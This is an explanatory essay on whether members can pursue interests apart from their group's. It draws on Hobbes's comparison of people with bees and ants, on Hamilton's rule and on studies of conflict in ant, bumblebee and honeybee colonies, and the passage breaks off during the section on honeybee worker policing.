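# Whether individual goals can diverge from a group's goals: worker ants, cells in a body and people

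## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Philosophers and biologists have long compared human societies with the colonies of social insects. Most members of a typical ant colony never breed, but feed, clean and defend the brood of one or a few queens. Similarly, nearly all the cells in an animal's body live and die serving the body, and only eggs and sperm can start a new individual. People live in groups too, but they have children of their own and opinions about what the group should do. Some writers have drawn the political conclusion that, because people can have goals of their own, they will act as one only if somebody herds them.

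### Hobbes on bees and ants

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes raised the comparison in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* (1651). Just before it, he argues that agreements are worthless unless someone enforces them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words." In his view, large numbers alone do not help, because people who each follow their own judgement will quarrel over how to use their strength. He adds that a common enemy unites them only until the war is over.

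Hobbes then considers an objection. Bees and ants live sociably, and Aristotle counted them among the political creatures, yet nothing directs them except their own judgements and appetites, so someone might ask why mankind cannot do the same. Hobbes's heading for the passage, which Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Common-Wealth* preserves, describes these animals as living in society "Without Any Coercive Power". In an earlier book, *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, he had similarly asked why men who foresee the benefit of concord cannot keep it up "without compulsion".

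*Leviathan* gives six answers, three of which are about people's tendency to quarrel. People compete for honour and dignity, which leads to envy, hatred and then war. They have language, so they can make good look like evil and stir up discontent. And they distinguish injury (a wrong) from damage, so they take offence where an animal would not. Hobbes thought people were most troublesome when they were most at ease, because that is when they like to show off their wisdom by correcting their rulers.

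The other three matter more for what follows. Hobbes wrote that among bees and ants the common good does not differ from the private good, so each creature serves the colony by following its own inclination. A human being enjoys what he has by comparing it with what others have, and so cannot be content with a good that everyone shares. Bees and ants also lack reason and therefore see no fault in how their colony is run, whereas a great many people think they could govern better than their rulers do, and their attempts at reform end in civil war. Finally, bees and ants agree by nature, while people agree by covenant, which is artificial. Hobbes thought human agreement could last only under a common power, meaning one man or one assembly that everyone fears and to whom everyone hands over the right of governing himself.

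None of this involves reproduction, which entered the argument much later, from evolutionary biology. The psychologist Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, argued that natural selection produces mostly self-serving opportunists in any species where all members have a chance of becoming parents, because the animals that cooperate are also genetic competitors. That condition holds for humans and all other vertebrates. Campbell warned his audience that he was offering "quasi-scientific speculation", but he kept the idea in a later paper, *A Naturalistic Theory of Archaic Moral Orders*, where he argued that the first urban societies all had to overcome the parts of human nature that this competition had produced.

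Edward O. Wilson, who had spent his career studying ants, gave a more famous version as a joke. In *The Coherence of Knowledge*, Wilson (1998) told a Harvard audience that socialism works and that Karl Marx "just had the wrong species." He said in the same speech that people have nothing to learn from ants about morals or politics, but that comparing the two can reveal some broad principles.

### The argument in steps

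Put together, the old political half and the newer biological half make an argument of five steps:

1. A member that cannot reproduce has no interest apart from that of its group.
2. Worker ants and body cells cannot reproduce.
3. People can reproduce, and they also think about which ends to pursue.
4. So people's goals can diverge from the goals of their group.
5. So people must be herded if they are to act as one.

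Two of these claims are empirical: that workers and body cells cannot reproduce, and that people can reproduce and deliberate. Nobody disputes the claim about people, but the claim about workers is false as it stands. According to Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *The philosophy of social evolution*, workers are fully sterile in only a few species of ant. In most species, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, although the vast majority never activate their ovaries. Body cells constantly copy themselves by dividing, but they ordinarily cannot produce a new animal.

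The opening premise, that sterility leaves a member with no separate interest, is a theoretical claim. Whether it is true depends on what an interest is, and it is false on the standard biological account described below.

The remaining two steps are inferences, and neither is safe. Even if members who cannot reproduce have no interests of their own, it doesn't follow that members who can reproduce do have them. Similarly, the fact that people without cars have no trouble parking doesn't show that people with cars do. To get from human reproduction to diverging goals, one must also show that being able to reproduce *creates* a separate interest and that people's goals follow their reproductive interests. The step to herding is weaker still. Even if goals *can* diverge, they may not do so often enough to stop a group from acting, and herding may not be the only way to bring them back together.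 Affection, habit, persuasion or a fair share of the proceeds might be enough, but that has to be settled by evidence, and Hobbes had no experiments to support his answer.

### Goals and reproductive interests

A goal, in the ordinary sense, is an outcome that an agent represents and pursues. A reproductive interest is whatever would pass on the most copies of an individual's genes, whether or not the individual wants it. For example, a woman might use contraception all her life because she wants no children and would rather spend the time on her work. She achieves her goal but probably acts against her reproductive interest. She has made no mistake, because spreading her genes was never her goal.

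A worker ant has a reproductive interest in the technical sense, but we need not suppose that she has any view about it. When biologists write of the purpose of an organism or a colony, they mean what its parts appear designed to achieve. Strassmann and Queller (2007) point out in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* that "purpose" in this sense is a metaphor, just as "natural selection" is a metaphor because there is no real selector.

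The word "altruism" also needs defining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) explains that biologists measure its costs and benefits in expected offspring, so motive is irrelevant. For example, a woman who gives up a career to raise four children may be very unselfish, but she is not an altruist in the biological sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* adds that biologists typically apply the label to any trait that carries a cost to the individual, even a small one with no net loss of fitness.

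This matters because the five-step argument starts with reproductive interests and ends with goals. Hobbes's reasons were all about goals and opinions, such as wanting honour or thinking the government incompetent. People can have these whether or not they have children.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. The comparison with the population is needed because any two people share nearly all of their DNA, whether or not they are close kin. Relatedness is 1 between clones. In humans it is 1/2 between parent and child, averages 1/2 between full siblings, 1/4 between half-siblings and 1/8 between first cousins, and is 0 between people who are no more genetically alike than two people picked at random.

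In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton used this quantity to explain how natural selection could favour helping at a cost to the helper. If the help costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the relative *b* extra offspring, selection favours it when

*r* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose that a woman who helps her sister has one fewer child as a result, and the sister raises three more. Then *r* × *b* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so genes that dispose people to such help will spread. If she gave the same help to a first cousin, the product would be 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and those genes would become less common. Campbell quotes Hamilton as saying that in a world where genes strictly determined behaviour, no one would die to save a single person, but everyone would die to save more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins.

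A simpler form of the rule applies to a worker ant, who rears her mother's young in place of her own. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, multiplies the extra siblings she rears by her relatedness to siblings, and the offspring she gives up by her relatedness to offspring. In a family with one mother and one father, both figures are 1/2. (In ants, bees and wasps, a genetic system called haplodiploidy makes a female more closely related to her sisters than to her brothers, but the average is still 1/2.) Even a fertile daughter therefore does better by staying at home if she adds more siblings to the brood than the number of offspring she gives up. If she could add five siblings or raise four young of her own, staying gives her 2.5 and leaving gives her 2.

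Bourke's definition of conflict follows from the same arithmetic. Members of a group are potentially in conflict when the value of a trait that would best spread one member's genes differs from the value that would best spread another's. This cannot happen in a clone. Leaving mutations aside, every cell in a young body has a relatedness of 1 to every other, so a skin cell loses nothing genetically by leaving reproduction to the eggs or sperm. If one of its own descendants founded the next animal instead, that animal would carry the same genes.

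A sterile worker ant can still have interests of her own. Body cells have no separate interests because they are genetically identical, and their sterility has little to do with it. Worker ants usually are not identical, and a worker that can never lay an egg is still more closely related to some ants than to others. If she can influence which of her relatives the colony raises, her interests may differ from the queen's. Strassmann and Queller report that sterile workers find ways to pursue such interests.

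Sterility may even be a product of conflict. In *Insect Societies*, a short 1995 text on Principia Cybernetica Web, Campbell reasons that early in ant evolution each sterile worker would have gained both by becoming fertile herself and by keeping her sisters sterile.

Biologists disagree about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson claimed that it "almost never holds", and over a hundred biologists defended it. In *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents*, Birch examines the criticism and begins by separating two versions of the rule, because critics and defenders do not always have the same one in mind.

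### Selection within and between groups

One way to explain how helping can spread is through kinship. Another is to separate competition among the members of a group from competition among groups, since the two can favor opposite behaviors.

Within a group, members who do not help have an advantage over those who do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with vervet monkeys, some of which give an alarm call when they see a predator. A monkey that keeps quiet is less likely to draw an attack and still benefits from the others' calls. But groups with many callers may do better than groups with few.

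For example, imagine two groups of 100 animals, where one has 80 cooperators and the other has 20. Each animal leaves 1 + 4 × (the share of cooperators in its group) offspring, except that cooperators leave 0.5 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

| | Group with 80 cooperators | Group with 20 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 4.2 | 1.8 | |
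| Offspring per cooperator | 3.7 | 1.3 | |
| Offspring of all non-cooperators | 84 | 144 | 228 |
| Offspring of all cooperators | 296 | 26 | 322 |
| Cooperators' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators' share after | 77.9% | 15.3% | 58.5% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises across the two groups combined. The group with many cooperators grew to 380 while the other grew only to 170, so most of the next generation comes from the group where cooperators were common.

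This result depends entirely on the groups being different. If each group had started with 50 cooperators, the cooperators' share would have fallen from 50% to 45.5% in both, and therefore overall. The result also may not last. If the two groups stay apart, the cooperators' share will keep falling within each. If all 550 offspring mix and form new groups at random, the new groups will be nearly alike and the cooperators' share will start to fall everywhere. The biologist George Williams raised objections of this kind in the 1960s. According to Campbell, Williams doubted that sizeable groups could come to differ in a self-sacrificing trait at all, and thought that if they did, selection within the groups would soon eliminate the trait. Partly because of him, according to a later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most evolutionary biologists stopped taking group selection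 seriously for a time.

The two approaches are closer than that dispute suggests. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, shows that in a population divided into groups, *r* can be read as the fraction of the total variance in a trait that lies between groups. In the example, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share of cooperators differs from the average by 0.3, so the variance between groups is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and *r* is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. A cooperator adds 0.04 offspring to each of 100 group members, itself included, for a total benefit of 4. Cooperating also reduces its own offspring by 0.5. By Hamilton's rule, cooperators increase because 0.36 × 4 = 1.44 is greater than 0.5, and they would increase for any *r* above 1/8. If the two groups are identical, *r* is 0 and cooperators decline.

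Frank also works out how much competition to expect inside a group. In his model an individual's success is its share of the group's output multiplied by that output:

*w* = (*z* / *z*<sub>g</sub>) × (1 − *z*<sub>g</sub>),

where *z* is how hard the individual competes with its neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *z*<sub>g</sub> is the group's average. Competing harder wins a bigger slice and shrinks the cake. Selection settles at *z* = 1 − *r*: no competition in a clone, all-out competition where *r* is 0, and every degree in between. The five-step argument has room for only two kinds of creature, those with interests of their own and those without. In Frank's model it is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on *r*. The balance also assumes that better groups really do produce more. Where shortage of space or food holds every group to the same output, competition within groups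 takes over.

### Two meanings of herding

To herd people can mean to coerce them (Hobbes's sword), so that they act together because others punish or prevent deviation. But people also move as a herd when each copies the others instead of acting on what he knows, even if nobody threatens them. A driver who slows down because a police car is behind her is responding to coercion. She shows herd behaviour if she follows the traffic left at a fork although her own map shows that she should go right.

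The two are easy to confuse because they often occur in the same place. Campbell discusses them close together, as ways a society keeps its customs. People tend to adopt the opinions of those around them, which isn't coercion, but groups also coerce their members by putting the most pressure on whoever deviates most.

The conclusion that people must be herded is about coercion, since the supposed problem is that they want different things. Herd behaviour, in which people copy each other, can occur even when they want the same thing. Two drivers at a fork in the road may be heading for the same town, and one may follow the other despite having the better map.

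Hobbes also describes more than one problem. He says a multitude cannot defend itself partly because its members hold different opinions about "the best use and application of their strength". They share the goal of surviving the attack but disagree about means, so a trusted signal or an agreed way of deciding might be enough. The threat of force, which Hobbes calls the sword, is for people who would still go their own way after the decision.

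## Worker ants: where genes make workers and queen agree and disagree

Worker ants look after the larvae, so even a worker who never lays an egg can affect which of her relatives grow up. Ants have an unusual way of determining sex, which can make a worker three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers.

### How ants inherit their genes

A queen ant mates at the start of her adult life and stores the sperm. If she fertilises an egg, it has two sets of chromosomes, one from her and one from the father, and grows into a female. Whether that female becomes a worker or a new queen usually depends on how much food she gets as a larva. If the queen leaves the egg unfertilised, it has only her set of chromosomes and grows into a male, which has no father. This system is called haplodiploidy, and bees and wasps share it.

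A worker's relatedness to a full sister is the probability that the sister inherited the same copy of a gene picked at random from the worker.

- Half the time, the gene came from their father. He had only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm were identical and the sister certainly has the gene.
- Half the time, it came from their mother. She has two sets and passes on a random half of her genes, so the sister has it with probability 1/2.

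The total for a sister is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A brother has no father, so he cannot inherit the genes the worker got from hers, and the total for him is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The queen is related by 1/2 to both her sons and her daughters.

Many queens mate with more than one male. If a queen has mated with *k* males who father equal numbers of daughters, two of her daughters have the same father with probability 1/*k*. A worker's average relatedness to her sisters is then

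1/2 × 1/*k* + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 + 1/(2*k*).

Her relatedness to her brothers stays at 1/4, since the fathers contribute nothing to them.

| Queen's mates (*k*) | Worker to sister | Worker to brother | Average, equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

*Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, a survey of ant species, found that queens mate with a single male in 31% of species and with more than two in 33%. The highest number of mates was 26.

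### Why the 3/4 figure does not explain sterile workers

Hamilton noticed in 1964 that a female ant can be more closely related to her sister than to her own daughter. Other things being equal, she would pass on more genes by staying to raise sisters than by leaving to raise her own offspring. This seemed to explain why sterile workers had evolved many times among ants, bees and wasps but rarely elsewhere, and why the workers in these groups are all female.

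But workers also raise brothers. Suppose a worker whose queen mated once can raise either ten siblings or ten offspring, half of them male in each case. Weighted by relatedness, the siblings are worth 5 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 5, and the offspring are worth 10 × 0.5 = 5. Her lower relatedness to brothers exactly offsets her higher relatedness to sisters.

A worker might do better by raising mostly sisters, but this advantage disappears once other workers do the same. If every colony raised three new queens for each male, the average male would mate with three queens, so each brother would be worth three times as much. A brother would then be worth 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, the same as a sister. A worker's own offspring, at three daughters for each son, would also average 3/4, because each son would be worth 3 × 1/2 and each daughter 1/2.

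Termites are a further problem. They inherit genes much as humans do, with two parents for every individual, yet they have workers of both sexes. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015) write in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* that eusociality has evolved roughly 10 to 20 times, about half of them in species without haplodiploidy. Strassmann and Queller point out that most haplodiploid species never became social.

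There is also a simpler explanation for why ants, bees and wasps became social so often. In solitary species of this group, mothers already build nests, catch prey and defend their young, so it may have been a small step for daughters to do the same for their siblings. Fathers do none of this, which would explain why sons did not become workers.

### The case for lifelong monogamy

The explanation that largely replaced Hamilton's starts from a daughter's average relatedness of 1/2 to her siblings. Under Bourke's version of Hamilton's rule, selection then favors staying at home if she can raise even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If her mother has mated with two males, her average relatedness to her siblings is only 3/8, and selection favors staying only if she can raise more than four siblings for every three offspring she gives up.

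The biologist Jacobus Boomsma therefore proposed that permanent worker castes evolved only in families founded by one female and one male who stayed paired for life. A termite king and queen live together. An ant queen's mate does not stay with her, but she stores his sperm and never mates again. Lifelong pairing matters because a daughter who has lost the ability to mate would remain a worker even if her mother found a new partner and started producing half-siblings. The explanation also covers termites, since full siblings are related by 1/2 in ordinary families too.

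Monogamy by itself leaves a daughter indifferent between staying and leaving, so something else has to make staying more productive. Strassmann and Queller describe two likely advantages. A daughter who stays in a safe nest with food inside it, like a termite in a log, avoids the risk of dying on the way to a new one. Where the young depend on an adult who forages, a second adult is a form of life insurance. If each adult has a 60% chance of surviving until the young are grown, adding a second adult raises the brood's chance of having a carer throughout from 60% to 84%.

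The best-known evidence for the monogamy explanation is a 2008 study by W. O. H. Hughes and colleagues, who used a family tree of bees, wasps and ants to infer how many males ancestral queens had mated with. Eusociality had arisen independently eight times in the tree, and each time the ancestral queens had mated with one male.

Olejarz and colleagues object that most ancestral species in the group seem to have been monogamous anyway. They say the same method could show that haplodiploidy is essential to eusociality, because all eight ancestors were haplodiploid. If half of the ancestral species had been monogamous, all eight ancestors would be monogamous by chance only once in 256 tries. If 95% had been, this would happen about two times in three. So the finding fits the monogamy explanation but is a weak test of it. Davies and Gardner (2018) note in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility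 in insect societies* that researchers have also found an association between monogamy and helping siblings in birds and mammals.

### A model in which promiscuity favours sterility

Olejarz and colleagues, including Martin Nowak, who had earlier criticised Hamilton's rule, also built a mathematical model to show that monogamy isn't needed. The model begins with workers who can no longer mate but still lay some unfertilised eggs, which become males. A mutation then stops some workers from laying. Whether the mutation spreads depends on how many males already come from the queen and on how much more productive a colony becomes when some of its workers are sterile.

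Suppose the mutation is recessive, meaning that a worker must inherit it from both parents to be sterile. While it is rare, whether it spreads depends on the colonies where the queen has one copy and one of her mates carries it. Half of her daughters will be sterile if he is her only mate, but only a quarter will be if he is one of two.

In one example, the queen lays 80% of the males when no workers are sterile and 90% when a quarter are. When queens mate once, the mutation spreads if making half the workers sterile raises the colony's productivity by at least 2.7%. When queens mate twice, it spreads if making a quarter of them sterile raises productivity by at least 1.2%. If a few sterile workers help a lot but more add little, the mutation may spread only when queens mate twice.

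Davies and Gardner showed that this result depends on the restrictive assumption that the mutation sterilises every worker who inherits two copies. Under single mating, a mutation that sterilised only half of them would also produce colonies where a quarter of the workers are sterile, so double mating would lose its advantage. They generated 100,000 random versions of the model, allowing mutations of different strengths. In 10,304 of them, sterility could spread only under single mating. In 55,841 it could spread under both single and double mating, and in 33,855 under neither. No version allowed it to spread only under double mating.

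They also asked how much sterility would eventually evolve. In one example, 69% of workers end up sterile if queens mate once, 58% if they mate twice and 48% if they mate four times. But promiscuity can favour sterility when a sterile worker reduces the colony's output or causes other workers to have fewer sons, because a worker loses less by harming more distant relatives. Davies and Gardner doubt that this kind of sterility is common, and their reply seems persuasive to me on the central point that monogamy helps voluntary sterility to evolve, even if sterility can sometimes evolve without it.

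The two sides are partly discussing different events. In a 2016 commentary on the model, Doebeli and Abouheif divide the history of ant workers into stages. Workers first lost their wings but could still mate and lay eggs of both sexes. They then lost the ability to mate, which biologists often call the point of no return, and could produce only males. In a few of the nearly 300 genera, they also lost their ovaries. Olejarz and colleagues model the decline of egg-laying in workers that already cannot mate, whereas Boomsma's explanation is about how such workers arose.

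Evidence also suggests that monogamy helped eusociality first evolve but wasn't strictly required. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* combined a model with measurements from the wasp *P. gallicus*. In the model, eusociality could evolve even if queens mated two or three times, provided that colonies grew fast enough. At the observed growth rate, it could evolve only if queens mated once.

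Who makes the worker sterile also matters. *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* reports that a mother's number of mates has no effect if she imposes sterility on her daughters, because she is equally related to all her offspring whoever their fathers are. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, accepts that mothers may manipulate daughters who help only temporarily. But he denies that maternal coercion can establish a permanent worker caste, and he limits his claim about monogamy to colonies with such castes.

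### Sons or daughters

A worker and her mother, the queen, have different interests in the ratio of new queens to males, even when the queen has mated only once and the worker's siblings are worth as much to her on average as her own offspring. The relevant ratio is of the food and care given to each sex. If a new queen takes as much food and care to raise as three males, a colony that raises equal numbers of both gives queens three times as much as males.

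The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so equal investment in the two sexes is in her interest. If the population invested more in females, males would be scarce and each would have more mates, so she would gain by producing extra sons. Likewise, she would gain by producing extra daughters if the population invested more in males.

When queens mate with *k* males, a worker is related to her sisters by 1/4 + 1/(2*k*) and to her brothers by 1/4. Workers gain by shifting food towards sisters until males are so scarce that a brother's extra matings make up for his lower relatedness. This happens when the ratio of investment in females to investment in males equals the ratio of the two relatednesses, 1 + 2/*k*. Workers therefore do best at 3 to 1 if queens mate once and 2 to 1 if they mate with two males. A queen does best at 1 to 1, so workers come close to agreeing with her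 when she has many mates.

Robert Trivers and Hope Hare worked out the 3 to 1 figure in 1976 and compared it with data from ants. In species likely to have a single, once-mated queen, investment was closer to 3 to 1 than to 1 to 1, which suggested that workers were at least partly getting their way.

Comparisons between species are hard to interpret, however, because species differ in many other ways. For example, *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* reports that the median share of investment in new queens was 32% across 11 populations of seven bumblebee species. On the simple theory, neither the queen nor the workers should favour less than 50%, so something else must affect the ratio in bumblebees.

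A better test compares colonies of the same species whose queens have had different numbers of mates. Suppose some queens have mated once and others twice, and overall investment in the population is 2.5 to 1 in favour of females. A brother is then worth 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 to a worker. Workers whose mother mated once should raise sisters, because each sister is worth 0.75 to them, but workers whose mother mated twice should raise brothers, because each sister is worth only 0.5 on average. The theory therefore predicts that colonies will specialise in one sex or the other depending on how often the queen has mated.

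In *Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants* (1994), Liselotte Sundström tested this in Finland on *Formica truncorum*, a species of wood ant. Each nest in her study population had one queen. Colonies raised mostly females when the queen had mated with one male, and mostly males when she had mated with several.

In 1996 she and her colleagues published a study of a related ant, *Formica exsecta*, that showed how workers do it. The researchers compared the eggs with the brood that survived. Strassmann and Queller report that queens laid the same proportions of male and female eggs however often they had mated, but workers whose mother had mated only once killed many of the male larvae. The killing was wasteful for the colony as a whole, which had already fed those larvae, but it served the workers' reproductive interest by leaving more food for their full sisters.

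Workers of another ant species, *Leptothorax acervorum*, seem to reach a similar result without killing males. *Ant workers selfishly bias sex ratios by manipulating female development* used genetic markers to study this species, in which some colonies have one queen and others have several. Workers in single-queen colonies, which were especially closely related to females compared with males, raised mainly new queens, while workers in colonies with several queens raised mainly males. As the title indicates, they did this by influencing how female larvae developed.

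The pattern does not hold everywhere. Brown and Keller (2000), in *Colony sex ratios vary with queen number but not relatedness asymmetry*, also studied *Formica exsecta* but found that the sex ratio depended on how many queens a colony had, not on how much more closely workers were related to females than to males. One proposed reason is that colonies with many queens raise new ones when they need to replace their own. Relatedness is therefore only one influence on the sex ratio. But Sundström's results are hard to explain if workers have no interests apart from their mother's, because the workers destroyed brothers she had produced.

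### Infected pupae

In other situations, a worker and her colony have almost exactly the same interest, even when the worker's life is at stake. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, studied fungal infection in pupae of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*. A pupa is an ant between larva and adult, and in this species it lies immobile in a cocoon. Researchers already knew that workers open the cocoons of fatally infected pupae, bite them and disinfect them, which kills the pupae before the fungus can spread. They also knew that workers find these pupae by chemicals on their surface. The chemicals barely evaporate, so a worker must be touching the pupa or very close to it to detect them (*Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*).

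But the chemicals might have been just a by-product of illness, in which case infected pupae should have produced them whether or not workers were there. To test this, Dawson and colleagues infected some pupae, gave others a harmless sham treatment, and kept each pupa either alone or with two workers.

Ants rub their surface chemicals off on each other, so the team had to tell the pupa's own chemicals apart from those the workers had left on it. For three weeks, they fed the workers sugar containing a heavy form of carbon, which marked the workers' chemicals. They then analysed 323 worker pupae and 103 queen pupae over 42 hours.

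In worker pupae, two surface chemicals increased only when the pupae were both infected and kept with workers. Immune genes became more active in all infected pupae, including those kept alone. The amount of fungus in a pupa did not predict how much of either chemical it produced. So the smell appears to be a signal that infected worker pupae give when workers are present to receive it.

The team also coated healthy pupae with extract from either signalling or non-signalling pupae. Workers opened those coated with the signalling extract more often, but the difference was only just significant for worker pupae (*p* = 0.0496 on a one-sided test). The evidence was somewhat stronger for queen pupae (*p* = 0.0145).

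Hamilton's rule explains why such a signal might evolve. A worker pupa with a fatal infection loses almost nothing by dying sooner, and she may save many relatives from the fungus. Even low relatedness would be enough to make this worthwhile, which matters because the ants came from supercolonies, large populations with many queens where nestmates are often not close relatives. The signal may have evolved earlier, when the ants lived in smaller families.

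Infected queen pupae did not signal. The measurements suggest that they were controlling the infection, not hiding it at the colony's expense, even though a queen pupa has more to lose because she might recover and have thousands of offspring. Queen pupae received about 940 fungal spores each, compared with about 95 for the much smaller worker pupae, but the amount of fungus in them peaked and then fell almost threefold, while in worker pupae it kept rising. Healthy queen pupae also had 35% higher activity in the immune genes than healthy worker pupae, which may have helped them fight the fungus.

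The queen pupae therefore seem to have been getting better, which would explain why they did not signal. Dawson and colleagues expect that a queen pupa would signal if the fungus overwhelmed her, but they did not test this case, in which her interest would be most likely to differ from the colony's. If she had a small chance of recovery, she would do best to wait, but the colony might do best to kill her at once.

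### What sterility settles

The main thing a worker can lose by helping her colony is the chance to have offspring, and a sterile worker has no such chance to lose. If the queen has ten mates, a fertile daughter who could leave and start her own family would gain by staying only if she could raise about 1.8 siblings for each offspring she gave up, whereas a sterile daughter gains by raising any siblings at all. In this respect sterility does bring a worker's interest closer to her colony's.

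When workers lose the ability to mate, a conflict over who becomes the next queen also disappears. Bourke points out that in an early insect society, where workers could still mate, a worker might replace her own mother. She would lose nothing genetically, because she is as related to her offspring (1/2) as to her siblings (1/2 on average). But her mother would get grandchildren (1/4) in place of children (1/2), and her full sisters would get nieces and nephews (3/8) in place of siblings.

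Even sterile workers are in conflict with the queen over sons and daughters. A *Formica* worker with no ovaries would gain as much from killing her brothers as one who could lay eggs.

It also doesn't show that becoming a worker was in her interest. A female larva who becomes a queen can have offspring related to her by 1/2. If she becomes a worker and a full sister becomes queen instead, the sister's offspring are related to her by only 3/8. Her mother and the adult workers have no such stake in which larva becomes queen, and they control the food. Bourke suggests that this control often prevents the larva's separate interest from having any effect. She may become a worker because nobody fed her enough to become a queen.

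Workers may also fail to pursue an interest because they lack information. When a queen has had two mates, a worker would gain by giving more food to larvae who share her father (relatedness 3/4) and less to those who do not (1/4). According to Bourke, workers do not favour their full sisters in this way because they cannot tell them from half-sisters. Feeding all the larvae alike therefore does not show that the workers' interests are identical to the colony's.

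## Honeybees and wasps: workers that lay eggs and workers that destroy them

Honeybee workers can reproduce, and some try. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks report in *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a hive, but only about 0.1% of adult males are workers' sons. Other workers eat most of the missing eggs. This behaviour, called worker policing, is a large part of why honeybees look so selfless.

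### What workers are still able to do

Honeybee workers, like those of most social wasps, ants and bees, cannot mate but can lay male eggs. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks name some exceptions. Workers in four genera of ants and two of stingless bees have lost their ovaries, and those of the leafcutter ant *Atta* cannot lay viable eggs. The three researchers suspect that generations of policing led to this sterility, but they cannot test the idea because nobody knows whether these insects' ancestors policed each other.

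Bumblebee workers can lay male eggs, but if inseminated they can also produce daughters and found colonies. In *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism*, Zhuang, Colgan and colleagues (2023) artificially inseminated 30 workers and 30 queens of the buff-tailed bumblebee, and 25 of the workers and 27 of the queens produced daughters. The workers' colonies completed the whole life cycle and raised new queens, but they averaged 14 workers, compared with 137 in colonies founded by queens.

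The team also tested whether workers would mate naturally. They kept young workers for five days and then introduced them to males. Of 90 workers kept alone, 41 mated. None of the 90 kept in a box with an egg-laying queen mated, but 29 of 90 did when a wire mesh had kept the queen from touching them. So these workers can mate as queens do, but contact with a queen prevents it. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that mated workers might take over wild colonies that lose their queen early, but their experiments were in the laboratory.

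Even so, workers rarely have many sons while their queen is alive. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) collected genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps whose workers have functional ovaries. Workers produced less than a tenth of the males in 72% of the species and more than half in only 10%.

### The arithmetic of sons

A worker is related by 1/2 to her own son and by 1/4 to the queen's son, her brother. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. He inherits a random half of his mother's genes, so the figure is half the worker's relatedness to her sisters. If *k* males father equal numbers of daughters, this is

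1/2 × (1/4 + 1/(2*k*)) = 1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

| Queen's mates (*k*) | Worker's own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son | Gain from replacing another worker's son with a queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.188 | +0.063 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

Honeybee queens mate with about ten males. Genetically, a worker does best if the colony raises her own sons, next best if it raises the queen's sons, and worst if it raises other workers' sons. If she eats another worker's egg and a queen's son grows up in its place, her average relatedness to the male raised increases by 0.10. If the queen had mated only once, it would fall by 0.125. The break-even point is two mates, and above that every worker gains both by laying eggs and by destroying the eggs of others.

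The queen is related by 1/2 to her sons and by 1/4 to her workers' sons, so she gains by eating workers' eggs no matter how many males she has mated with.

According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Christopher Starr suggested in 1984 that workers should inhibit each other, and Francis Ratnieks worked the idea out in a genetic model in 1988. Nobody had yet shown that honeybees do this.

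### The egg-removal experiment

*Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) supplied the evidence a year later. Lecture slides from the University of Sussex describe the procedure. The researchers took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They used forceps to move both kinds into neighbouring drone cells, the large cells in which bees raise males. They then put the comb into another hive, above a grid that kept that hive's queen away, and checked it at intervals. After an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone, but the queen-laid eggs were still there.

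In earlier experiments, honeybee workers killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about 50% of queen-laid ones. If they made that many mistakes in ordinary life, policing would seriously harm the colony. But they may have killed so many queen-laid eggs because the eggs had been moved with forceps or placed in an unfamiliar hive. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports what happened when eggs were left where the queen had laid them. Over two days, workers removed only 9.6% from drone cells and 4.1% from worker cells, and the queen soon refilled most of the empty cells.

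### How many workers would lay if nobody stopped them

Policing removes eggs, but it could also explain why so few workers lay any. To find out, in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004) calculated how many workers would evolve to lay eggs if no one destroyed them.

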